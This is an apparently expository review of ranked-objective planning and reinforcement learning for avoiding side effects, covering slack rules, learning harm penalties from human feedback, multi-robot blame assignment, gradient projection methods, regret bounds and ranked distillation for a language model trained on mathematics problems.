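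Both can hold only if γ(1 + γ) < 1, so γ must be below about 0.62. With R = 1 and γ = 0.95, allowing the detour requires a slack of at least 0.093, but ruling out the wall requires one below 0.05. An agent with enough slack for the detour may therefore push against the wall forever, since doing so incurs no penalty. Tercan and Prabhu add that penalizing the agent by 1 for every move until it arrives does not solve the problem.

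Relative slack accepts any action whose value is at least 1 − η times the best action's value. A delay of k moves multiplies the value by γᵏ, so the agent may take a detour of that length if η is at least 1 − γᵏ. (The paper prints the condition as η > γᵏ, which does not follow from its definition.) Relative slack limits the length of each detour but not the number of detours, so the agent can still delay its arrival forever.

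A fixed threshold fails differently. If the threshold is R and rewards are discounted, only the final move into the goal meets it, so everywhere else the agent pursues the goal and ignores the bad squares. Without discounting, every action that keeps the goal within reach is worth R, so the agent can keep meeting the threshold without ever reaching the goal.

A longer maze shows a problem that remains even when the second objective pushes the agent to finish. Four rows contain bad squares, with a penalty of 5 in the first and last rows and 4 in the two between. Avoiding any row takes two extra moves. A sensible agent might avoid the worse squares and cross the milder ones, but none of the three rules allows this. Relative slack treats all the detours alike because they are equally long. Under absolute slack, discounting means that the same delay loses more value near the goal. With R = 1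 and γ = 0.95, the detour round the last row loses 0.093 and the one round the row before it loses 0.084, so any slack that allows the last detour also allows the one before it. A fixed threshold low enough to permit the detour round the first row also permits all the later ones.

In the simple maze, applying slack once to the whole policy is enough. The detour loses 0.093 in total and never arriving loses 0.95, so a slack of 0.1 permits the detour but still requires the agent to arrive. Tercan and Prabhu look for repairs that keep the action-by-action values, although their main proposal adjusts the policy directly.

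One repair, called informed targets, changes how the agent estimates an action's task value. The usual estimate assumes that the agent will pursue the task perfectly from the next move on. The new one uses the move the agent would actually select using the second objective. This stops the endless detours but can make the values oscillate. While the agent plans to enter the goal, pushing against the wall seems to delay it by only one move, so pushing counts as acceptable. The agent may then plan to keep pushing, which lowers the value of pushing until it is unacceptable again, and the cycle restarts. A buffer can keep the oscillation from affecting behavior, but the policy then depends on the agent's initial values. The method covers only two objectives and does not solve the longer maze.

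Their other repair records a running total in the state, and it works when the top objective is to keep that total within a limit rather than to reach a goal. In their example, a company reimburses a driver's tolls up to a budget, and the driver wants the most enjoyable trip that stays within that budget. Each state records the money left. On arrival, the driver receives a reward for the pleasure of the destination if the tolls were within budget, and otherwise a penalty proportional to the overspending. Ordinary single-reward methods can solve this problem, though recording the total creates many more states. With several ranked limits, the agent must also find out which ones it can meet together. Tercan and Prabhu suggest adding the limits one at a time, but note that a learning agent can hardly tell an impossible combination from one that is slow to learn.

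The new reward provably puts completed trips in the same order as the original ranking, but the proof does not cover trips with uncertain tolls, where the agent maximises expected reward. Suppose the penalty for overspending is 10 points. A trip with a 99 per cent chance of reaching a destination worth 100 and a 1 per cent chance of overspending has an expected reward of 98.9, so the agent prefers it to a trip within budget that is certain to earn 50. To make the agent more careful, the designer has to raise the penalty, which amounts to choosing a weight.

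## Whether the planner knows what counts as harm

Slack, thresholds and bands change how a planner compares penalties, but they can't supply a missing penalty. In the three-route example, suppose route C crosses a wooden floor and scratches it, which the owner would rate at 9 points, but the robot's recorded penalty for C is 0. A harm-first planner with no slack and a task-first planner with a slack of 6 steps both take C. The robot walks 6 steps further than on route A and reduces the true penalty only from 10 to 9. With the correct figure, both planners would take B, which is shorter than C and does less harm.

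Slack limits how many steps the task-first planner can waste, but neither ordering limits the harm. Both planners would still take C even if its true penalty were 900. The slack estimate is also wrong, because the owner would conclude that six extra steps avoid all harm.

Planning makes such gaps in the record more dangerous. Among the routes within the slack, the planner chooses the one with the lowest recorded penalty, so it will prefer a route whose harm nobody has recorded to any route with a recorded harm.

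### Ways to learn the penalty

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared five sources of feedback from which an agent can learn the penalty after deployment:

- Random queries: the agent picks a state and an action at random, and a person gives the exact penalty. This is the most informative answer possible, but few people could say whether pushing a box over one square of rug deserves a 5 or a 7.
- Approval: the person only accepts or rejects the action. The agent records 0 if the person accepts it and a fixed penalty if not, which in the tests was the highest penalty in the problem. Strict approval rejects every harmful action, while lenient approval rejects only severely harmful ones.
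- Corrections: the agent follows its usual policy while a person watches. If the agent chooses a harmful action, the person stops it and names an acceptable one, or the least harmful if all cause harm. The agent records 0 for that action and treats every other action in that state as harmful, even if some are not. Someone has to watch the whole time.
- Demonstrations: the person performs the whole task a few times. Wherever the person's action differs from the agent's policy, the agent records its own action as harmful, although the person may simply have had another habit. It learns nothing about places the person did not visit.
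- Exploration: the agent follows its task policy but tries a random action 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the time, and receives the penalty directly. This needs no supervision, but in the real world the agent could cause the harm it is learning about. The tests used a simulator, whose designer already has to know the penalties.

The next table applies the four kinds of human feedback to the original routes, where C is harmless. Each route's whole penalty falls on its first step, delivery is required, and the agent assumes actions without a record are harmless. Lenient approval rejects only penalties above 9. The harm-first planner with no slack and the task-first planner with a slack of 6 make the same choices.

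| Feedback | Recorded penalties for A, B, C | Choice, all routes open | Choice, C blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 10, 8, 0 | C | B |
| Strict approval | 10, 10, 0 | C | A |
| Lenient approval | 10, 0, 0 | B | B |
| Corrections | 10, 10, 0 | C | B |
| Demonstrations | 10, none, none | B | B |

Strict approval and corrections produce the same record when C is open. When C is blocked, a person giving corrections picks B as the least harmful choice, so the agent records 0 for B. Under strict approval, the person rejects both A and B, so the robot takes A because it is faster. From a demonstration of route C, the robot learns only that something is wrong with A, so it switches to B and still dirties the rug.

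No one can give feedback on every state, so the agent estimates the missing penalties with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. In box-pushing, the forest used two state features, whether the robot was pushing the box and which of three surfaces it was on. These features have only six combinations, so a few answers can cover the whole grid, but a single false label for pushing on wood may affect the prediction for every wooden square.

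### Results by type of feedback

On grids where the robot could avoid the harm, corrections needed few samples. Random queries and strict approval reduced harm substantially with 500 samples, out of a maximum of 7,000. Lenient approval did less well because it gave no information about mild harms.

Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but they did not always minimise harm, even when the agent received more of them. Saisubramanian and colleagues explain that demonstrations contain too few examples of harmful actions and don't distinguish mild from severe harm, and that the person's safe route may exceed the agent's slack. When harm was unavoidable, demonstrations matched the other methods except strict approval, which did worse, as in the table.

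The exploration rate made little difference. In the driving problem, random queries and approval covered much more of the map than exploration did, because an exploring car stays near the path it would take anyway. Exploration's limited coverage was enough in the tests, where the car could avoid a splash by slowing down on the same road. It may not be enough when avoiding harm requires a long detour, since a robot that explores around route A could easily miss the scratches on route C.

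These tests did not measure the effect of human error. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that people respond slowly and sometimes give inaccurate feedback, but leave that problem to later work.

### When the state leaves out the cause

The forest can only use features that the agent's state includes. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested what happens when the state omits the cause of the harm. In box-pushing, they removed the surface type, leaving only whether the robot was pushing the box. In driving, they removed puddles and pedestrians, leaving only the car's speed. The agents became worse at learning about harm and avoiding it.

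More feedback doesn't solve this problem. Pushing the box is harmful on the rug and harmless on bare floor, but the agent sees the same features in both cases, so it can only predict the average harm. If that average is 2 points per step, the predicted harm for the three routes is 20, 24 and 32 points, and every planner takes A, the route that does the most damage. If delivery is optional, the harm-first robot never touches the box.

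The car would learn that speed itself is harmful. Driving slowly everywhere doubles the cost of the trip, so a task-first planner with a slack of 15 per cent can't do it. Its model lacks the features it would need to slow down only at the puddles. The designer could add them, but first somebody has to work out what they are.

### Choosing where and how to ask

Different kinds of feedback have different gaps, so an agent might do better by combining them. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* presents an agent that chooses both the states to ask about and the form of the question. It also allows a person to rate how severe a harm is or pick the safer of two actions, and it can use the direction of the person's gaze. The agent repeats four steps until its budget runs out:

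1. It groups states with similar features.
2. It asks more questions in groups where the latest feedback differed most from its earlier predictions. It uses the earlier predictions because retraining on the new answers would hide the mistakes.
3. It chooses a form of feedback based on how informative that form has been, how likely the person is to respond and how much effort a response takes. It also gives some preference to forms it has rarely tried.
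4. It retrains its model of harm on the answers.

Corrections again reduced harm with the least feedback when the agent used only one form. In a box-pushing task, demonstrations followed by corrections led to less harm than the reverse order when feedback was limited, but in a task with fragile vases and unavoidable harm, it was better to start with corrections. A designer would rarely know the right order in advance, so there is good reason to let the agent choose. Its adaptive choices matched or outperformed the other selection methods in four simulated domains, although the simulated person always answered accurately.

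The agent then planned with an equally weighted sum of task reward and penalty. In the two domains with unavoidable harm, the average cost of completing the task rose from about 36 to 49 in one and 63 in the other. The paper says its method does not substantially affect task performance, but a user who wanted to limit delays might disagree. A ranked planner could use the same questions and cap the delay with slack.

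Recent work also looks at how much effort feedback takes. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes yes-or-no ratings as fast and easy to give, but notes that a robot needs more of them because each carries less information. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets people correct a robot by moving things in its surroundings as well as by pushing the robot. The owner could move the rug out of the way, and the robot could treat that as evidence about what the owner wants.

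### Harm from a sequence of actions

All the feedback so far attaches a penalty to one action in one state, but some harms depend on what happened earlier. A user may accept an occasional splash but object if the car drives fast through puddles for much of the journey. A fixed penalty per puddle can't express this, because a splash that is acceptable early in the trip may be unacceptable after many others. The agent could add a count of splashes to its state, but that makes the original planning problem larger, perhaps too large to solve.

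Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, keep the history in a separate component called a finite state controller, which is a small set of nodes with rules for moving between them. After each step of a trip, the controller receives a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the car was going fast and whether there was a puddle. It then moves to another node, which serves as a rough record of the trip so far. At the end, it predicts whether the whole trip caused no harm, mild harm or severe harm.

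The agent learns the controller from complete trips that a person labelled with one of these categories. The labels don't show which nodes the controller should have passed through, so the agent uses expectation–maximisation. It estimates the likely nodes from its current rules, adjusts the rules to fit those estimates, and repeats.

To plan, the agent combines each state s with a controller node u. The probability of moving to a new pair is

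P(u′, s′ | u, s, a) = T(s, a, s′) δ(u′ | u, σ)

Here σ stands for the facts about the step, and δ is the learned probability that they move the controller from u to u′. In this larger problem, the harm depends only on the latest pairs and facts, so a linear program can solve it. The program maximises task reward while keeping the task loss within the slack and the expected frequency of each kind of harm within a set bound, which makes the problem a constrained MDP instead of a ranking.

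With four nodes, the controller classified about 67 per cent of test trips correctly in both box-pushing and driving. With eight, it classified 91 per cent correctly in box-pushing and 93 per cent in driving. It learned from only 75 labelled trips in box-pushing and 300 in driving.

Srivastava and colleagues compared their planner with the lexicographic one. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 simulated trips that involved harm when the slack was 20 per cent of the task value. For the whole-trip tests, the percentages include only trips with severe harm.

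| Test | Task only | Lexicographic, perfect harm model | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing, single-action harm | 97 | 97 | 0 |
| Driving, single-action harm | 100 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Box-pushing, whole-trip harm | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Driving, whole-trip harm | 100 | 99 | 0 |

The lexicographic planner failed even on harms from single actions, where it knew every penalty, so ignorance of the harms can't be the main reason for its failure. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the failure to how the planner divides its slack. In a small box-pushing test, the robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box, which would use exactly its total slack of 5. But with γ = 0.99, the rule allowed each action to lose only 0.05, so the planner never considered wrapping. Saisubramanian and colleagues had reduced harm with a lexicographic planner on similar grids, probably because they did not apply this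 rule strictly.

The comparison therefore doesn't show that a ranking is unsuitable for harms that build up. A planner that applies slack to the whole policy could use the same pairs of states and nodes, and minimise predicted harm within the slack. It would also produce a policy when the constrained planner's bounds are impossible to meet. In box-pushing, the constrained planner found no solution with a slack of 15 per cent and no harm allowed.

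The controller also depends on the designer to choose the facts it receives. If puddles are not among them, it can't count trips through puddles, however many labels it has. In *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) use neural networks instead, which can also handle continuous states and actions. They report better results than the previous best method for single-action harms. Srivastava and colleagues prefer a controller partly because people can understand it more easily than a black-box model.

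### Harm that several robots cause together

Feedback on one robot can't reveal a harm that occurs only when several robots act at once. To teach robots about the noisy floors studied by Choudhury and colleagues, a person has to judge combinations of actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of robots. Five robots with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every joint state.

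Choudhury and colleagues collect approval by having a person judge either random combinations or those that arise while the robots follow their task policies and sometimes explore. In box-pushing, the results from random combinations improved steadily with more feedback and came close to those from a perfect model of the harm. Feedback on the robots' own paths gave erratic results, because the model didn't generalise well to combinations the robots had rarely tried. In a second problem, where painting robots could block narrow corridors, both methods eventually removed about half of the harm.

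The robots then use lexicographic Q-learning, which estimates action values from experience instead of computing them from a model. Each robot learns its task values alone and discards actions that exceed its slack. It shares the remaining actions with its neighbours, and together they choose the combination with the lowest predicted harm. Six box-pushing robots avoided about 60 per cent of the harm this way, compared with around 50 per cent when each learned separately from an equal share of the penalty. The best result was a 90 per cent reduction with seven robots, which used about 36 per cent of their slack on average, whereas the smaller teams used between 3 and 7 per cent.

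The method assumes that feedback has no errors and that the designer already knows which robots can cause harm together. A robot left out of the right group can't learn to avoid harm it causes together with that group. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* also argues that this kind of coordination becomes impractical for large teams. Its central monitor instead divides the joint penalty so each robot can plan by itself.

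The monitor compares the current penalty R with the lowest penalty R_min,i that would have resulted if robot i had done something different, such as carrying a smaller shelf. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot i's score is

bᵢ = ½ (R_max + R − R_min,i)

where R_max is the highest possible joint penalty. The monitor then divides R among the robots in proportion to their scores. Suppose R is 6 and R_max is 10. Robot 1 is carrying a large shelf through a corridor, and a smaller one would have lowered the penalty to 2. Robot 2 already has a small shelf, and a larger one would have raised the penalty to 10. Their scores are 7 and 3, so robot 1 receives 4.2 points of blame and robot 2 receives 1.8. Robot 2 still takes some blame although it could not have reduced the harm.

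These shares apply only to what the robots did under their original policies. If they all change their policies, they may cause harms that the monitor has not yet assigned to anyone. The paper trains a model to predict blame in new situations, and the training data can include the monitor's "what if" cases. With 100 robots, the full method took about 6 minutes in an underwater problem, 19 minutes in a warehouse and nearly five hours in a kitchen.

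Blame assignment determines which agent should avoid a known harm, but it doesn't identify new harms. The monitor must get a model of the joint penalty from its designer or from human feedback, and it varies only the features that this model connects with harm. If the model includes shelf size but not noise, the robots can learn to keep the corridor clear while still making enough noise to wake people in the building.

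## Whether the ranking holds when policies are learned

A planner with a model can compute values to any desired precision, and the guarantees of lexicographic value iteration depend on that precision. An agent that learns by trial and error, as Choudhury and colleagues' robots did, has only estimates based on the actions it has tried. Its estimates for two actions will almost never tie exactly, and it may mistake a harmful action for a harmless one.

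Most research on learning ranked rewards does not study side effects in the sense of harms that the task model leaves out. The closest tests penalize collisions or unsafe squares separately, but the designer specifies the penalty in advance and the agent receives it directly. Other tests rank destinations, walking speed or the quality of written answers. These tests provide evidence about whether a learned policy can follow a ranking, but not about whether it avoids unforeseen damage.

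### Learning a value for each reward

Q-learning is a standard way to learn action values. After each move, the agent shifts its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Gabor and colleagues adapted the method to ranked rewards in 1998, and Skalse, Hammond and colleagues generalised their version in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The agent keeps one estimate per reward and updates each of them after every move:

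Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢ max Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The maximum covers only the actions a′ that come within a tolerance τ of the best on every higher-ranked reward. Lexicographic value iteration prunes actions with the same test, using η in place of τ.

Like slack in planning, the tolerance τ restores ties broken by estimation errors. A harm-first robot might estimate the penalties of two harmless routes at 0.01 and 0.03. With τ = 0, as in the 1998 version, it takes the first route even if that route is twice as long. With τ = 0.05, it treats the routes as tied and takes the faster one.

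Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- All rewards are bounded.
- Either every reward is discounted, or every policy is certain to end the task.
- The learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The tolerance is above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions in the same state, for every reward.

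The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a designer can't know the smallest difference before the agent has learned the values. Taken literally, it also rules out exact ties, and without ties a strict ranking never uses the second reward. The proof presumably needs only the smallest nonzero difference.

Any other tolerance has a weaker guarantee. In the limit, the loss on each of the top two rewards is at most τ/(1 − γ), the same form as the planning bound. At γ = 0.95, a tolerance of 0.05 can therefore lead to a loss of up to 1 point on each. The loss on the third reward and any below it has no such bound. A tolerance can keep an action that the exact ranking would discard, and if that action then scores best on the second reward, its value on the third could be anything. If the rewards are ranked delivery, harm, then speed, the guarantee covers delivery and harm but not speed.

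The designer could instead let the tolerance shrink during training. If it shrinks faster than the estimates improve, the agent will permanently discard actions that actually tie, so Skalse and colleagues recommend shrinking it very slowly, though they have no proof that this works. They also suggest making the tolerance a fixed proportion of the best value, which helps when nobody knows the scale of a reward. A proportional tolerance works poorly for harm, because if the robot can avoid all harm, the best harm value is zero and so is the tolerance.

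An absolute threshold on the total causes a different problem. According to Tercan and Prabhu, Vamplew and colleagues showed in 2011 that thresholded Q-learning beats a weighted sum when no weight selects the best compromises, such as route B. They also found that it fails when the thresholded reward arrives during the task instead of at the end, because action values count only future rewards. Suppose an owner will accept a total penalty of 10, and the robot has already done 8 points of damage. It can finish quickly with 7 more points or slowly with 1. Because 7 and 1 are both below 10, the robot finishes quickly, for a total of 15. Many side effects build up during a task like this.

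### Learning the policy directly

Action values are awkward to use when the agent has very many possible actions, such as every angle of a steering wheel. Policy-gradient methods instead represent the policy as a function with adjustable parameters θ, often the weights of a neural network. They repeatedly adjust θ by a small step along the gradient of an objective, which is the direction that improves the objective fastest.

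In the policy-gradient version by Skalse and colleagues, the agent first improves the top objective K₁ and records the level it reaches, k₁. It then solves

maximise K₂(θ) subject to K₁(θ) ≥ k₁ − τ

and continues down the list, adding one limit per objective. A price λ enforces each limit, as in the Lagrangian method for constrained MDPs. The agent does not have to wait for one stage to finish before starting the next, because it can run them together at different speeds. With two objectives, each step follows

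(β₁ + λβ₂) ∇K₁ + β₂ ∇K₂

where ∇K₁ and ∇K₂ are the gradients and β₂ shrinks faster than β₁ as training goes on. At any moment the agent is therefore following a weighted sum, and the ranking comes from how the weights change.

The penalty weight changes more slowly than the policy it regulates. Szepesvári found that this arrangement kept the policy swinging between extremes in a small two-action problem, but Skalse and colleagues prove that their method converges whenever the single-reward algorithm it builds on converges. They apply the result to two common algorithms, A2C and PPO. The ranked version of A2C reaches a local optimum, which no small change to the policy can improve. The ranked version of PPO comes close to the best policy overall, but the proof assumes networks with two layers, and the remaining error vanishes only as those layers become infinitely wide.

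These results describe the policy at the end of training. Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms do not guarantee safety during learning, and the condition for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action, including the harmful ones. The method therefore needs a simulator or a harm that people can tolerate during training, as does learning a penalty by exploration.

### Safety tests against constrained methods

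Skalse and colleagues tested their algorithms on three simulated tasks, each with a reward for performance and a cost for unsafe events. The ranked agents minimised cost first and maximised reward second. LDQN used Q-learning with a neural network, while LA2C and LPPO were the ranked versions of A2C and PPO.

The other agents used constrained methods. RCPO kept the average cost below a limit, AproPO kept both the average reward and the average cost within set ranges, and VaR_AC kept the cost below the limit with a probability of at least 0.95. Each algorithm ran ten times on each task.

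| Task | Unsafe event | Cost limit for constrained methods | LDQN | LA2C and LPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Cart leaves a safe region | 10 | Highest reward of the safer agents | Safe, but lower reward |
| Crossing a grid | Agent enters an unsafe square | 5 | Lowest cost, no reward | Highest reward |
| Driving through a busy intersection | Collision | 1 | As many collisions as a random driver | As many collisions as a random driver |

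On the cart task, RCPO and AproPO were also quite safe, while VaR_AC did poorly. LDQN matched the reward of agents that ignored the cost, but its cart sometimes left the safe region. An agent can earn a high reward on this task without leaving that region, so LDQN had not found the policy that the ranking requires.

In the grid, a random push moved the agent with probability 0.1 at every step, so a trip to the goal could end on an unsafe square. LDQN mostly stayed near its starting point, like the harm-first planner that leaves the box where it is. It had the lowest cost and so did best by the ranking the agents were given, although Skalse and colleagues describe its behavior as a failure to obtain reward. LA2C and LPPO were more useful because they followed the ranking less strictly. They earned more reward than RCPO and VaR_AC, with similar costs.

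The intersection is the most worrying case for side effects. Avoiding collisions ranked first, but none of the algorithms learned to do it, while all of them increased their reward for reaching the destination. The paper calls this failing gracefully, because an agent that makes no progress on its first objective can still improve on the second. Ranking harm avoidance first therefore restrains a learning agent only to the extent that the agent can learn to avoid the harm.

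The comparison with constrained methods is also less direct than it looks, because the agents were solving different problems. The constrained agents were allowed some cost, while the ranked agents were trained to minimise it. The experiments still support using a ranking when nobody knows what level of safety is achievable. Adding rewards also does not slow learning much. On randomly generated MDPs with 256 or 512 states, learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards.

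### When improving one objective undoes another

Later gradient methods change the direction of each step instead of penalizing lost performance. Suppose a policy has only two parameters, and at their current values the gradient of harm avoidance is g₁ = (1, 2) and the gradient of task reward is g₂ = (3, −4). An objective's rate of change along a direction is the dot product of its gradient with that direction. Moving the parameters along g₂ changes harm avoidance at a rate of 1×3 + 2×(−4) = −5, so following the task gradient makes the harm worse.

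Projection removes the part of g₂ that opposes g₁:

d = g₂ − [(g₁ · g₂)/(g₁ · g₁)] g₁ = (3, −4) + (5/5)(1, 2) = (4, −2)

Along this direction, harm avoidance changes at a rate of 4 − 4 = 0 while task performance still improves. An earlier method by Uchibe and Doya projects gradients this way.

Tercan and Prabhu point out that a zero rate of change protects the higher objective only for infinitely small steps. If that objective curves downwards on both sides, any larger step in a direction where its rate of change is zero makes it worse. They therefore require the step direction to lean towards g₁ by at least an angle Δ. In the example, an angle of about 27 degrees gives the direction (3, 0).

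| Direction | Rate of change, harm avoidance | Rate of change, task |
|---|---|---|
| g₂ = (3, −4), no projection | −5 | 25 |
| (4, −2), level projection | 0 | 20 |
| (3, 0), Δ of about 27 degrees | 3 | 9 |

The larger angle protects harm avoidance even when the step has some length, but the task improves less than half as fast as under the level projection. (The figures are invented. In one of their own tests, Tercan and Prabhu used an angle of 2 degrees.)

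The algorithm improves the top objective until it reaches a threshold, then moves to the next one and projects its gradient against the gradients of the higher objectives. If a higher objective later drops below its threshold, the algorithm returns to it. It can also be set to ignore higher objectives that are well above their thresholds, which allows them to fall closer to those thresholds. The proof that higher objectives never get worse assumes sufficiently small steps and smooth objectives with a single peak, and the objectives of a neural-network policy rarely have that shape.

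Tercan and Prabhu tested the method on mazes with bad squares, in settings where thresholded Q-learning fails because it ignores past penalties or because slack stops the agent from reaching its goal. When avoiding bad squares came first and speed second, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy with a 90 per cent success rate. When reaching the goal came first and avoiding bad squares second, 4 of 10 did. Both mazes concern harm along a path, so they are among the better evidence on side effects. Nine of the 20 runs fell short of that success rate, which shows how much can depend on the random starting point of training.

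In a third test, unrelated to harm, the agent searched a tree for a fruit that matched ranked preferences over six nutrients. Thresholded Q-learning and level projection both failed, while the method with a suitable angle succeeded. The result was sensitive to the angle, so the designer has one more parameter to tune.

### Projection without hand-set thresholds

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *LPPG-RL* that the projection method of Tercan and Prabhu and the policy-gradient method of Skalse and colleagues both need thresholds that match the scale of each reward. They say a designer can find these thresholds only through prior knowledge or repeated tuning.

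Their method computes a gradient for every objective, then looks for the direction closest to the lowest-ranked gradient g_M that opposes none of the others:

minimise ‖d − g_M‖² subject to gᵢ · d ≥ 0 for every objective i

With two objectives, this gives the level projection (4, −2) from the example. With more, projecting against each gradient in turn can undo an earlier correction, so Qiu and colleagues use Dykstra's algorithm, an iterative procedure that stores its earlier corrections and converges to the right answer. With one destination, it found a direction in 0.9 milliseconds, compared with 18 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver they tried. With 100 destinations, it was no longer faster.

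Sometimes every direction opposes at least one of the gradients, so training stops. To prevent this, the agent picks a random number N before each update and considers only the top N objectives. If they still allow no movement, it drops the lowest of them and tries again. The agent therefore regularly trains on the important objectives alone, before training on the lower ones can create bad habits.

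The main tests used a square map with an obstacle between the start and the destination. Staying on the map ranked first, avoiding the obstacle second and reaching the destination third. The table gives average totals over 10 training runs of a million steps each, and higher is better throughout. A perfect score for avoiding the obstacle is zero.

| Method | Stay on map | Avoid obstacle | Reach destination |
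|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu's projection | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Ranked PPO (Skalse and colleagues) | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG without random N | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Agents trained with the other methods generally cut through the obstacle and collected more reward at the destination. Qiu and colleagues explain that the obstacle-avoidance score reached its threshold early in training, presumably before the agent had gone near the obstacle, after which the agent concentrated on the destination. So an agent can appear to satisfy a harm threshold only because it has not yet tried anything dangerous.

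Under a strict ranking, however, the last row of the table is the worst, because 98 is lower than 100 on the most important objective. The paper attributes the difference to random moves that the agent still makes during training, and counts the objective as achieved. That judgement is sensible, but it requires choosing how large a shortfall to tolerate.

The same thing happened when the researchers trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright first, move forward second and save energy third. Compared with PPO on a weighted sum with default weights, LPPG moved forward faster (108 against 62) and used less energy (16 against 27). It scored lower for staying upright (543 against 571), but the difference was within the variation between runs. This test used only ranked rewards and had no separate measure of harm.

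The theory has a gap when two objectives conflict, which is when ranking matters most. It guarantees that no objective gets worse only if each step is no longer than a limit proportional to gᵢ · d, the rate at which the higher objective improves. In a conflict, the level projection makes that rate exactly zero, as it does for (4, −2), so the permitted step is also zero. Leaning towards the higher objective's gradient would avoid this, but LPPG does not do so by default.

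Removing thresholds also removes the slack that lets a user limit the length of a detour. Qiu and colleagues let the designer relax individual limits, but these restrict how much each update may worsen an objective, not how long the final detour can be. Their criticism is therefore strongest against thresholds that exist only to make training work.

### Losses during training

A guarantee about the final policy does not cover what the agent does while it is learning. Regret measures how far the agent's results fall short of the best policy's, totaled over the whole learning period. With ranked rewards, each objective has its own regret.

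Hüyük and Tekin (2019), in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, analysed the simplest case, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards and its choice does not affect what happens next. If the agent knows in advance the best achievable average for each objective, at least approximately, its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however many choices it makes. This makes sense because the agent can compare each option with a known target instead of testing whether two noisy estimates are equal. For an agent without that knowledge, they prove only that regret grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero.

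This weaker guarantee may be of little use for side effects. If the regret on harm grew with the square root of the number of deliveries, an agent with 10 points of excess damage after 100 deliveries would have 100 points after 10,000. The excess damage per delivery would have fallen by nine-tenths, but the total would still be rising, and most of it could happen in the first week.

Xue and colleagues (2025) proved regret guarantees for ranked rewards in linear MDPs, where actions do affect later states. In a linear MDP, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of features that the agent knows from the start. The robot that could not tell the rug from bare boards does not meet that assumption, because its model lacks a feature for the type of floor. Both sets of results concern ranked rewards in general, not side effects.

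### Ranked rewards for language models

Developers of language models also have objectives that they would not trade freely against each other. For answers to mathematics problems, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, rank a correct result first, then good reasoning, then brevity. A longer version divides reasoning into correctness, verification and efficiency, which makes five objectives.

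The method starts by training specialist copies of a model, each for one or more of the objectives. A student model then writes its own answers, and the training system checks each one against the objectives in order. The specialist for the first objective that the answer fails becomes the teacher, and the student learns to imitate its word choices at each point in that answer. If correctness ranks above brevity, for example, the student is never trained to be brief on a wrong answer. If the answer passes every check, the student keeps doing what it did.

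A projection like the one in the two-parameter example then removes any part of the teacher's correction that opposes a higher-ranked specialist. This projection takes less computation because it works on the probabilities of the next piece of text instead of the gradients.

Jang and colleagues tested this on a model with about 30 billion parameters, using problems from three mathematics competitions. With three objectives and two specialists, the student kept all of the specialists' gains in accuracy and reasoning, within the margin of error, and 47 per cent of the gain in brevity. An equally weighted combination of the three rewards cut the average answer from 16,300 tokens (short pieces of text) to 6,200, but accuracy fell from 71.1 to 55.9 per cent. With 25 times as much weight on correctness, accuracy recovered to 70.0 per cent.

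With five objectives and four specialists, the student kept 91 per cent of the gain in accuracy and 89 per cent of the gain in correct reasoning. The best of the other methods kept 57 and 64 per cent respectively. The specialist was only about 4 percentage points more accurate than the original model, so the 34-point lead in retained accuracy amounts to about 1.4 points of actual accuracy.

Results for the lower objectives did not follow the ranking. Verification, in third place, ended slightly worse than in the original model, while brevity, in fifth, kept 28 per cent of its gain. If the answers became shorter because the model checked less, a strict ranking would have ruled out that trade. Jang and colleagues describe the method as a local heuristic and do not claim that it finds the best policy under the ranking. They also warn that strict routing can leave the later specialists with little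 role in training, since a student that keeps failing the early checks rarely learns from them.

Choosing the teacher by rank had a large effect. When the system assigned specialists at random, accuracy with five objectives fell below that of the original model. Projection increased the retained share of the accuracy gain from 54 to 91 per cent with five objectives, but with three it could affect only 0.6 per cent of answers. The experiment with five objectives used a single training run, so its margins of error do not include variation between runs.

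The study shows that training can largely protect a language model's highest-ranked objectives, but none of the five objectives measures harm. The student models only wrote answers to mathematics problems and took no actions that could damage anything.
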